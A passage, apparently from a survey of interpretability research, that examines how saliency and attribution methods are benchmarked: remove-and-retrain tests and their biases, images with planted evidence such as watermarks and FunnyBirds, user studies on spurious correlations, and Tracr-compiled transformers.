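Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, they say, either those inputs were uninformative or other inputs carry the same information.

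Because of this redundancy, ROAR can fail to show that a map is correct. Suppose two inputs are exact copies of each other and a model relies on one of them. If a map ranks that input first, removing it does not lower accuracy, because the retrained model can use the copy. Accuracy falls only when both are removed. Hooker and colleagues test several values of *t* partly to look for a sudden drop when the last copy is removed. Photographs are very redundant, as the 63.53 per cent figure shows, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

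ROAR also doesn't suit models that ignore some of their inputs. For such models, a random ranking can beat the best possible one unless the experimenter recomputes the scores after each round of training.

### The 2019 results

The main experiment used ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, including two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector. They also ran a reversed version of the benchmark called KAR, for "keep and retrain", which keeps the highest-scored pixels and overwrites the rest. The combinations of 18 rankings, five fractions of pixels, three datasets and two versions of the benchmark required 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

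The basic methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Each also appeared in several averaged versions. SmoothGrad, as described earlier, averages the maps *E* for *N* noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance:

$$E_{\text{SQ}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(x+g_n)^2,\qquad E_{\text{Var}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(E(x+g_n)-\bar E\big)^2 .$$

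Here *Ē* is the average map, which SmoothGrad returns, and *N* was 15. Suppose that over four noisy copies one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3, while another has a gradient of 1 every time. SmoothGrad gives them 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0. Both newer methods pick out pixels to which the output is sensitive, even if the direction of the effect keeps changing. Their scores differ by exactly *Ē*², which is small for many images, so the two methods usually produce similar maps.

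The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent, when only a tenth of the pixels remain. Lower accuracy is better for ROAR, which keeps the lowest-scored tenth, while higher accuracy is better for keep-and-retrain, which keeps the highest-scored tenth. The averaged methods in the table all use the plain gradient.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, ROAR | Birdsnap, keep | Food-101, ROAR | Food-101, keep |
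|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 62.64 | 80.87 | 82.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76 | 62.59 | 75.69 | 77.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

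On clean images, the networks reached 66.65 per cent accuracy on Birdsnap and 84.54 per cent on Food-101. Removing the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked most important and retraining therefore lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on both datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on all three datasets. On ImageNet, removing the pixels VarGrad ranked most important lowered accuracy to 10.41 per cent, compared with 63.53 per cent for random pixels.

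Hooker and colleagues concluded that the three basic methods are no better than a random ranking and often worse. (There are small exceptions. With 10 per cent of the pixels removed from Birdsnap, Guided Backpropagation scored 58.47 against 60.11 for random pixels.)

A ranking that does much worse than random must still contain some information. When the Birdsnap pixels are ranked by gradient, networks retrained on only the top tenth or only the bottom tenth reach almost the same accuracy, about 57 per cent, compared with about 38 per cent for a random tenth. This is probably because the rankings used signed scores, which put pixels with large positive gradients at the top and pixels with large negative gradients at the bottom, so both ends contain pixels the network is sensitive to.

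Hooker and colleagues found support for this when they squared the basic methods' scores, which produces the same ranking as ignoring the signs. All three methods then did slightly better than random. The finding that the most widely used saliency methods do worse than random therefore depends partly on how signs are treated, a choice that was also disputed in the debate over the randomisation tests.

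The large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad depends on averaging as well as squaring. It disappears in the keep-and-retrain columns, where both methods do worse than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad comes first. Hooker and colleagues regard keep-and-retrain as the weaker test because the methods' scores lie close together. Still, both versions test the same maps, and the best method differs between them, as it did between the two deletion orders.

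### Information in the shape of the mask

Part of the disagreement comes from the overwritten pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map marks the object, which ROAR then overwrites. The retrained network can't use the object, but it can infer the answer from the position of the overwritten pixels. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

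To separate this effect from the one ROAR is meant to measure, Rong and colleagues use mutual information, *I*, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask that records which pixels were overwritten, and *x*′ the resulting image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the surviving pixels provide to someone who already knows the mask, and this term should decide a method's score. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the overwritten image. If the overwritten pixels are easy to recognise, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's full contribution remains in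 the total. In the left-or-right task, the surviving pixels provide no information and the mask provides one bit, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks contain by training networks on CIFAR-10 masks without the pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, accuracy came close to 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for complete images. A small network could also distinguish overwritten pixels from original ones with almost no errors. SmoothGrad's poor result under ROAR could therefore be due largely to the class information in its masks.

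Rong and colleagues proposed a less conspicuous replacement for missing pixels. They set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages. They also tried a generative network, which produced more natural replacements but sometimes added details that weren't in the original image, such as new patterns on a dog's coat.

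On CIFAR-10, when the average colour replaced the removed pixels, the ranking from removing the most important pixels had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking from removing the least important. Using neighbour averages instead raised this correlation to 0.61. It also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other.

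Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Their benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses the neighbour averages and tests the original network, which is the one the maps are supposed to explain. Skipping retraining also cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

The rankings with and without retraining may agree even though the accuracies differ. With half the pixels replaced according to SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, retrained networks reached 67.5 per cent accuracy, while the original network reached 45.6. Distribution shift is still present but happens to affect the methods similarly. On Food-101, whose photographs are much larger, the new way of replacing pixels improved the agreement between removal orders only when the networks were retrained. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement fell slightly. Two removal tests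 can also agree because they share the same bias.

### The bias towards blurry maps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, came across one such bias while testing their own saliency method. Under ROAR on CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and another method that produces smooth maps. They suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they blurred their own maps and repeated the test. The blurred maps scored about as well as the other two methods.

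Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, turned this observation into a general argument. Let *A* be a saliency map for an image *X*, let *Z* stand for the network and the saliency method that produced it, and let *Ã* be a processed version of the map. If the processing uses only the map, as blurring does, then

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X).$$

By the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring a map therefore can't add information about the network, so if blurring improves a ROAR score, the improvement must have another cause.

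A two-pixel example shows how far the score can diverge from the information. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the first pixel. The saliency map is (2, 1) half the time, which ranks the first pixel higher, and (1, 2) the other half. ROAR deletes the higher-scored pixel by setting it to 0. When the map is (1, 2), the first pixel is left intact and still gives the label. Across both maps, the best possible retrained classifier is right 75 per cent of the time.

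Replacing both scores with their sum, then subtracting a small amount from the second, turns every map into (3, 2.9). The new map contains no information about which map the method originally produced, but ROAR now always deletes the first pixel, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the best possible score.

The example proves that a ROAR score can improve while a map loses all its information about *Z*, but not that the new map is worse. A network that classifies these images correctly must use the first pixel, so the constant map is always right about that pixel, while the original map was right only half the time. The constant map is right by luck, since subtracting from the first score instead would have produced a map that was always wrong. Like an edge detector's output, it would be the same for any network.

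Blurring real maps raises a similar difficulty. The average of several noisy thermometer readings of the same temperature contains no information that the readings didn't, but it is usually closer to the true temperature. Neighbouring pixels often matter together, so blurring a noisy saliency map could make it more accurate in the same way. A better score after blurring therefore isn't enough to show that the benchmark is flawed.

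A comparison of two random controls is more damaging to ROAR, because their scores differ widely even though neither uses any information about the network. Song and colleagues applied ROAR to CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, retrained networks reached 70.99 per cent accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.15 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, the figures were 61.95 and 5.33. The shape of the removed area explains the gap, since a network can often reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours, but a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

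Song and colleagues then processed real saliency maps with either a Gaussian blur or a maximum filter, which replaces each score with the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They compared mean accuracy before and after filtering in 81 cases, one for each combination of nine kinds of map, three datasets and three removal fractions. Under ROAR, the blur improved the benchmark result in 76 cases and the maximum filter in 74. Under ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76, so ROAD's less conspicuous pixel replacement doesn't remove the bias. Many of the individual differences were small, and the effect was strongest on the bird photographs. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already so coarse that filtering hardly changes them.

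Song and colleagues also measured the blurriness of each method's masks by total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels in a mask tend to have the same value. A straight line relating total variation to accuracy accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the fraction of pixels removed. This close fit can't show how much of a method's score is due to mask shape alone, because a method that correctly finds whole objects will also produce compact masks. They recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores and advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

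### What is left of the ranking

The most striking claim of the 2019 paper was that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad outperformed the other methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Randomly scattered pixels were therefore a weak control for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. In the rectangle experiment, removing a random shape lowered accuracy to 5.33 per cent. That experiment used a different dataset and training procedure, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 2019 ones, but the result makes VarGrad's 9.23 per cent on Birdsnap much less impressive. A fairer control would place masks of the same size and shape in random positions. Without one, we can't tell how much of the two methods' lead comes from finding the right pixels.

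The ranking of the other methods is even less certain. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues tested four versions of Integrated Gradients under ROAR's own procedure. The plain version came first, ahead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, and SmoothGrad came last. When they changed the replacement colour, SmoothGrad moved to first place. But Zhang and colleagues, also using ROAR on CIFAR-10, found that removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation hardly affected accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Integrated Gradients also did badly in their deletion test on ImageNet.

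The result that holds up best comes from a test without a saliency method. A fixed network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent on images with pixels removed, while a retrained network still reached 63.53 per cent on such images. A large drop in accuracy after deletion is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a saliency map found anything important. The use of controls has also held up, although the later experiments show that a control has to match the shape of what a method removes.

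*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), by Duan, Li and colleagues, responds to the conflicting rankings by proposing Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across multiple settings. This should make the result depend less on any one dataset or network, but it can't correct a bias that all the settings share.

In their early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues instead generated images from simple rules so that they would know what a correct saliency map looked like. They could do this only with very simple models, and the findings were a poor guide to results with more complex models and datasets.

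## Images with planted evidence

Experimenters can add evidence to photographs, or render detailed artificial scenes, and train an ordinary deep network on the result. These images are a compromise between natural images and those generated from simple rules. The experimenters know which pixels carry the evidence, but they still have to show that the network uses those pixels.

### Objects pasted into scenes

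Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced BAM, a benchmark that relies on comparisons of importance rather than exact values for each pixel. A dog, for instance, should matter more to a network that names objects than to one that names scenes. Yang and Kim cut out ten kinds of object and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, covering every combination. Each of the 100,000 images has an object label and a scene label, such as "dog" and "bamboo forest". They trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels.

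When Yang and Kim removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, about chance level for ten classes. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent and the object network's rose slightly.

The main score in BAM is the model contrast score. Let *G*(*f*) be the average attribution that a method gives to the object's pixels when it explains network *f*, with every map scaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

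$$\text{MCS}=G(f_{\text{object}})-G(f_{\text{scene}}).$$

If the averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the method scores 0.3. A method that draws the dog equally brightly for both networks scores zero.

Two other scores need only one network. The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives a region less attribution when an object is pasted over the original scenery. Choosing regions at random gives about 50 per cent. For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's outputs were almost the same with and without it, though the dog remained plainly visible. The rate is the share of images in which adding this dog changed the region's attribution by less than 10 per cent.

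Yang and Kim compared the gradient methods described earlier with TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV and Grad-CAM had the highest contrast scores. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the input dependence rate. In the test with the adjusted dog, most methods gave the dog's region much more attribution in over 80 per cent of images, but Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did not. The plain gradient's contrast score was low, however, so the choice of method depends on which kind of error matters more.

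Yang and Kim also varied how useful a dog was as a clue to the scene. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs in every image of one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them from the test images lowered accuracy on that class from 97 to 78 per cent. When dogs appeared in all ten classes, accuracy fell by only two points. The scores from TCAV and Grad-CAM followed these drops most closely.

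But the drops don't shrink steadily. They are between 14 and 21 points, in no clear order, for one to six classes, and stay within two points of zero for seven or more. The comparison therefore mainly shows that TCAV and Grad-CAM can distinguish networks that use the dog from networks that don't. It provides little evidence about whether they can measure finer differences.

### When two clues agree

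A background can also serve as the planted evidence. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images classified empty backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the association. They defined the correct map as one that marked the whole background and left the animal blank.

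They compared this mask with maps from 15 methods, using SSIM. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which ranked highest under ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. A second mask, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, raised all the scores to between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest. Because this mask was based partly on the method's own output, a high score mainly shows that the method's map of the background stays consistent when an animal is added.

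A network that classifies empty backgrounds accurately doesn't need the animal, but it may still use the animal when one is present. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on the two together. A map that highlights the animal could therefore be right.

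Zhou and colleagues also point out that a blank area in the shape of a dog doesn't prove that the network ignored the dog, because bamboo with a dog-shaped hole in it still contains the dog's outline, which the network could be using. They raise the same problem with BAM, which also cuts objects out along their edges. The objection applies less to BAM because it relies on relative importance and doesn't require the dog to get a score of zero, but its deletion checks use images unlike those the networks trained on.

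### Making the mark necessary

To be sure that a network uses a planted mark, Zhou and colleagues weaken all the other evidence. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. They then add a mark, such as a watermark, according to the new label. A network that ignores the mark can be right, on average, no more often than

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r).$$

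In an invented example, an experimenter randomly flips 40 per cent of the labels on photographs of two tern species, then watermarks every image now labelled "common tern". A network that identified every bird perfectly but ignored the watermark would match only about 60 per cent of the labels, so a network that reaches 97 per cent on new images must be using the watermark. A network limited to 60 per cent would have less than one chance in 10³³ of getting 194 of 200 test images right by luck.

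The network may still use the bird as well as the watermark. Suppose it adds 3 to the score for "common tern" if the watermark is present and subtracts 3 if it is absent, then adds 1 if the bird looks like a common tern and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The watermark determines every answer, so accuracy is 100 per cent. But the score for a watermarked image is 4 or 2 depending on the bird, so a saliency map that attributes some of the score to the bird is correct.

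Shapley values offer one way to divide the credit. For a network that reaches 97 per cent in the tern example, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 0.97 with the watermark alone, at most 0.6 with the bird alone and 0.97 with both. (Zhou and colleagues define "alone" so that losing the bird costs nothing when the mark already determines the label.) Averaging over the two orders gives

$$v_{\text{mark}}\ge\tfrac12\big[(0.97-0.5)+(0.97-0.6)\big]=0.42,\qquad v_{\text{bird}}\le\tfrac12\big[(0.6-0.5)+0\big]=0.05 .$$

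The watermark should therefore get at least 0.42/0.47, or about 89 per cent, of the credit. This figure depends on a convention for dividing the credit and does not measure how the network computes its answer.

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues set *r* to 0.5, so that the bird carried no information about the label. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, with one of five artefacts in each case: a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. The score for a saliency map is the share of its total attribution that falls inside the marked region *F*:

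$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|},$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of pixel *i* and *D* is the number of pixels.

The region has to include every place where a mark could have appeared. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class from the empty space at the top, so attribution there isn't a mistake. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier tests that counted only the mark present could reject correct maps for this reason.

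Zhou and colleagues expected scores close to 100 per cent, but none of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached them consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the marked region covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with the 40 per cent a random map would score. Methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, so someone checking an unmarked image could be misled about why the network gave its answer.

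Requiring 100 per cent is a little too strict. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher score, so even a perfectly accurate network could respond slightly to the bird, like the one that adds or subtracts 1 for it. A test that tracks attribution during training is less vulnerable to this problem. As a network's accuracy rises, it must rely more on the mark, so attribution to the mark should rise too. Only SHAP showed this pattern consistently, and only with watermarks. It also did better with large, obvious watermarks than with faint ones, although users need more help with the faint ones.

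Evidence can also be planted in text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, changed every article in reviews labelled positive to "the" and every article in those labelled negative to "a", and trained a network that weights words by attention. The network was more than 97 per cent accurate, but articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention and made up 7.9 per cent of the words. The network mixed information from neighbouring words before computing attention, so some of the weight on other words may reflect nearby articles. Even so, a reader looking for the words with the most attention would have missed the articles.

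Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better, and nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues then made the articles in one half of each review depend on the label and those in the other half uninformative. The models, especially one trained by reinforcement learning, now missed some of the informative articles and selected uninformative ones.

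### Birds with removable parts

Another approach is to measure what the network uses by changing the image without taking it outside the training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) renders 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the birds are three-dimensional models, the program can leave out any part and draw what would have been behind it.

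Half of the 50,000 training images had between zero and five parts removed at random. If the remaining parts matched several species, the network learned to give each of those species equal probability. A bird without a beak is therefore familiar to the network, unlike a photograph with grey pixels, so the network doesn't need retraining for the test.

FunnyBirds calls its test of the importance scores "single deletion". Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and record how much the score for the correct species drops. They add up the saliency map's scores inside each part and calculate the Spearman correlation *ρ* between these totals and the drops. Over *N* images,

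$$\text{SD}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n .$$

Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the model's score by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 respectively. A map that ranks the wings first and the beak second, but gets the rest right, has a rank correlation of 0.9 and a benchmark score of 0.95. Unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average.

Hesse and colleagues combine this correctness score with two others. Completeness measures whether a map picks out enough parts to determine the answer without including irrelevant ones. Contrastivity measures whether the map changes appropriately when the user asks about a different species. They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. One of the networks, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The table gives results for four methods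 that work on all three main networks. RISE, which the earlier benchmarks did not include, hides random parts of an image and measures how the output changes.

| Method | Correctness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Overall: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
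| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The overall scores look fairly good, but the correctness scores are much lower. On the transformer, gradient times input ranked the parts hardly better than chance. The highest correctness score in the study, RISE's 0.79, corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods can usually find the important areas but not measure how important each one is. They also acknowledge that a single score per part may be too simple a description of the network.

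The ranking also depends on the network. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients on VGG16 but well behind on the other two. A version of LRP designed for transformers scored 0.86 overall on ViT-B/16. BagNet had the highest overall score, 0.90. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so a saliency map describes its workings unusually well.

Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Retraining a network changed the overall score by up to 0.039 for the methods that Hesse and colleagues rechecked. Some large differences are just as hard to interpret. LIME got about 0.3 because it marks areas only as important or unimportant, so it scored zero on correctness and contrastivity. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single number can compare methods properly.

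The ground truth also has a weakness, because it comes from removing parts one at a time. If the tail and the beak are each enough to identify the species, removing either one may barely change the network's output, even though removing both would change it a lot. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the network as if it processed each part separately. Their completeness measure partly allows for such substitutes by accepting any set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

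Knowing the parts' locations also makes other tests possible. ProtoPNet, a network with built-in explanations, justifies an answer by matching a patch of the new image with a patch from the training data. Of 1,000 such matches, only 510 showed the same body part in both images, and about a quarter of the patches from new images didn't overlap the bird.

### Looking for an unknown signal

Unlike the experimenters in all these tests, someone checking a real classifier usually doesn't know where to look. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier.

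For a normal classifier, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. They rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, so the maps added little. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels in the bird-and-dog task, the maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99).

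Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later withheld the clue deliberately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class, such as the X-rays of children before puberty.

They also checked that each network had learned the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to another class, then added the signal. The "spurious score" is the share of these images that switched to the planted class. They counted networks scoring above 0.85 as spurious, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every class and signal as normal. Unlike accuracy on empty backgrounds, a high score shows that the signal can override the rest of the image, although it still doesn't show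 that the network ignores everything else.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps in three situations:

- If the user knows about the signal, the spurious network's map of a marked image should highlight it.
- If the user has only unmarked images, the spurious network's map should differ from a normal network's map, or the user will have no reason to worry.
- If a normal network sees a marked image, its map should not suggest that it relies on the mark.

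The saliency methods could detect visible signals such as tags and stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but they did less well with blur. On unmarked images, they couldn't reliably distinguish networks that relied on a planted signal from normal ones. They also highlighted marks that a normal network wasn't using, falsely suggesting that it relied on them.

The maps may be accurate even where they fail to expose the fault on unmarked images. An X-ray without a tag has no tag to highlight, and the spurious network may classify it using the same bones as the normal network, so an accurate map could look normal. This is still a problem for a user trying to find the fault, because accurate maps of untagged images won't reveal it.

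The user study led to a similar conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and told one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of influential training images or, as a control, only the predictions. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the spurious signals. In the informed group, only TCAV helped, and only when the signals were visible.

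*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal previously unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. A person would still have to be able to notice and interpret any measured difference between explanations, which the participants in the 2022 study failed to do.

### From planted marks to natural evidence

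A watermark or a cartoon beak is simpler than most evidence in a real photograph. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones, but they acknowledge that success on BAM does not guarantee that a method will work on natural images. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a controlled laboratory experiment. They tried adding realistic backgrounds and textured body parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed.

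Neither reply fully settles the matter. Planted evidence can make a test harder for some methods rather than easier, because difficulty also depends on the size and kind of evidence. Hesse and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and RISE lost points partly because the birds' parts are small, which wouldn't matter for an object that fills the picture. Adding background detail to FunnyBirds also still leaves birds made of five separate parts that never blend into each other. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current tests might not transfer to real use and calls for a shared collection of faulty models and datasets with planted clues.

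Zhou and colleagues propose that developers test their chosen method on planted evidence before using it to explain a real model. The developers would train other models that must use a known feature, then check that the method finds it. A hospital worried about tags on its X-rays could do this with its own images and network. The test would show whether the method can find such tags, but not whether it would find a signal that nobody had thought to plant.

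Researchers still use benchmarks without planted evidence. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers, with the same 1,000 natural photographs for each. One of its measures uses outlines of the objects in the photographs to check whether a map falls on the object. But an outline does not show what the network used, which may lie outside the object, as with the wolf and the snow.

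*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies removal tests to language models. It adjusts the attributions so that partly removing words leaves the same expected amount of information for every method. This prevents a method from gaining an advantage just by spreading its scores more widely or narrowly. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) tests methods that trace a language model's output to its training examples instead of to words in its input, and finds that no method is best across all tasks.

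## Transformers built to run a known program

Researchers who plant evidence in images still can't be sure what a network learned from them. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by not training the network. Their compiler, also called Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know from the program what each component does. They can then check whether a circuit-finding method picks out the right components.

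### From a program to attention heads

Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that acts as the model's memory, and add their results to it.

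A RASP variable holds one value for each position. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. Programs combine such variables with a few operations:

- An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position. Tripling `indices`, for example, gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. Tracr turns this operation into an MLP.
- `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Tracr turns the marks into the attention pattern of a head.
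- `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions. If a position has marked the first two values in [10, 20, 30], its result is 15. This average becomes the head's output.
- `selector_width` counts how many positions each position has marked.

Two lines are enough to count how often each token occurs:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

For the input "a b a", each *a* marks both *a*s and the *b* marks only itself, so the counts are [2, 1, 2].

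An attention head can't count directly, because its weights always add up to 1. Tracr solves this with a special token at the start of the sequence, which every position also attends to. The compiled model counts as follows:

1. The input layer gives each kind of token its own dimension of the residual stream, so *a* is (1, 0) and *b* is (0, 1). Other dimensions record the start token, the positions and a constant 1.
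2. At each position, the head gives a score of 100 to the start token and to every matching token, and 0 to the rest. The softmax function then converts these scores into weights. For an *a*, the start token and the two *a*s each get *e*¹⁰⁰/(3*e*¹⁰⁰ + 1), which is almost exactly a third, and the *b* gets almost nothing.
3. The head reads a 1 from the start token and a 0 from every other token. Its output is therefore the start token's share of the attention, *x* = 1/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the number of matches. This gives 1/3 at each *a* and 1/2 at the *b*.
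4. The MLP converts the share back into a count, *w* = 1/*x* − 1, which gives 2 and 1.

To compile a longer program, Tracr builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a head or an MLP, assigns these to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions and fills in the weights.

Compiled models can also show whether a method can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two programs that detect the letter pair "ab". One applies a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is *a* and the current one is *b*. Their outputs are identical, so only a method that examines the model's internals can tell them apart.

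Writing RASP by hand is slow, because the language has no loops or branches that depend on the input. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, assembled 121 programs with their compiled transformers, partly by asking language models to write the code. They checked each program against 1,000 inputs before and after compiling it. On 101 of the tasks, GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, wrote 57 correct programs, even with 20 examples in the prompt and five attempts at each task. Its pass rate in Python was 96 per cent. Weighting each program by its number of RASP operations lowered the model's score to 0.29 out of 1, because it did best on the easy tasks.

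### Why compiled weights look unnatural

One of Tracr's example programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction. A researcher could find the answer just by looking at the last of these.

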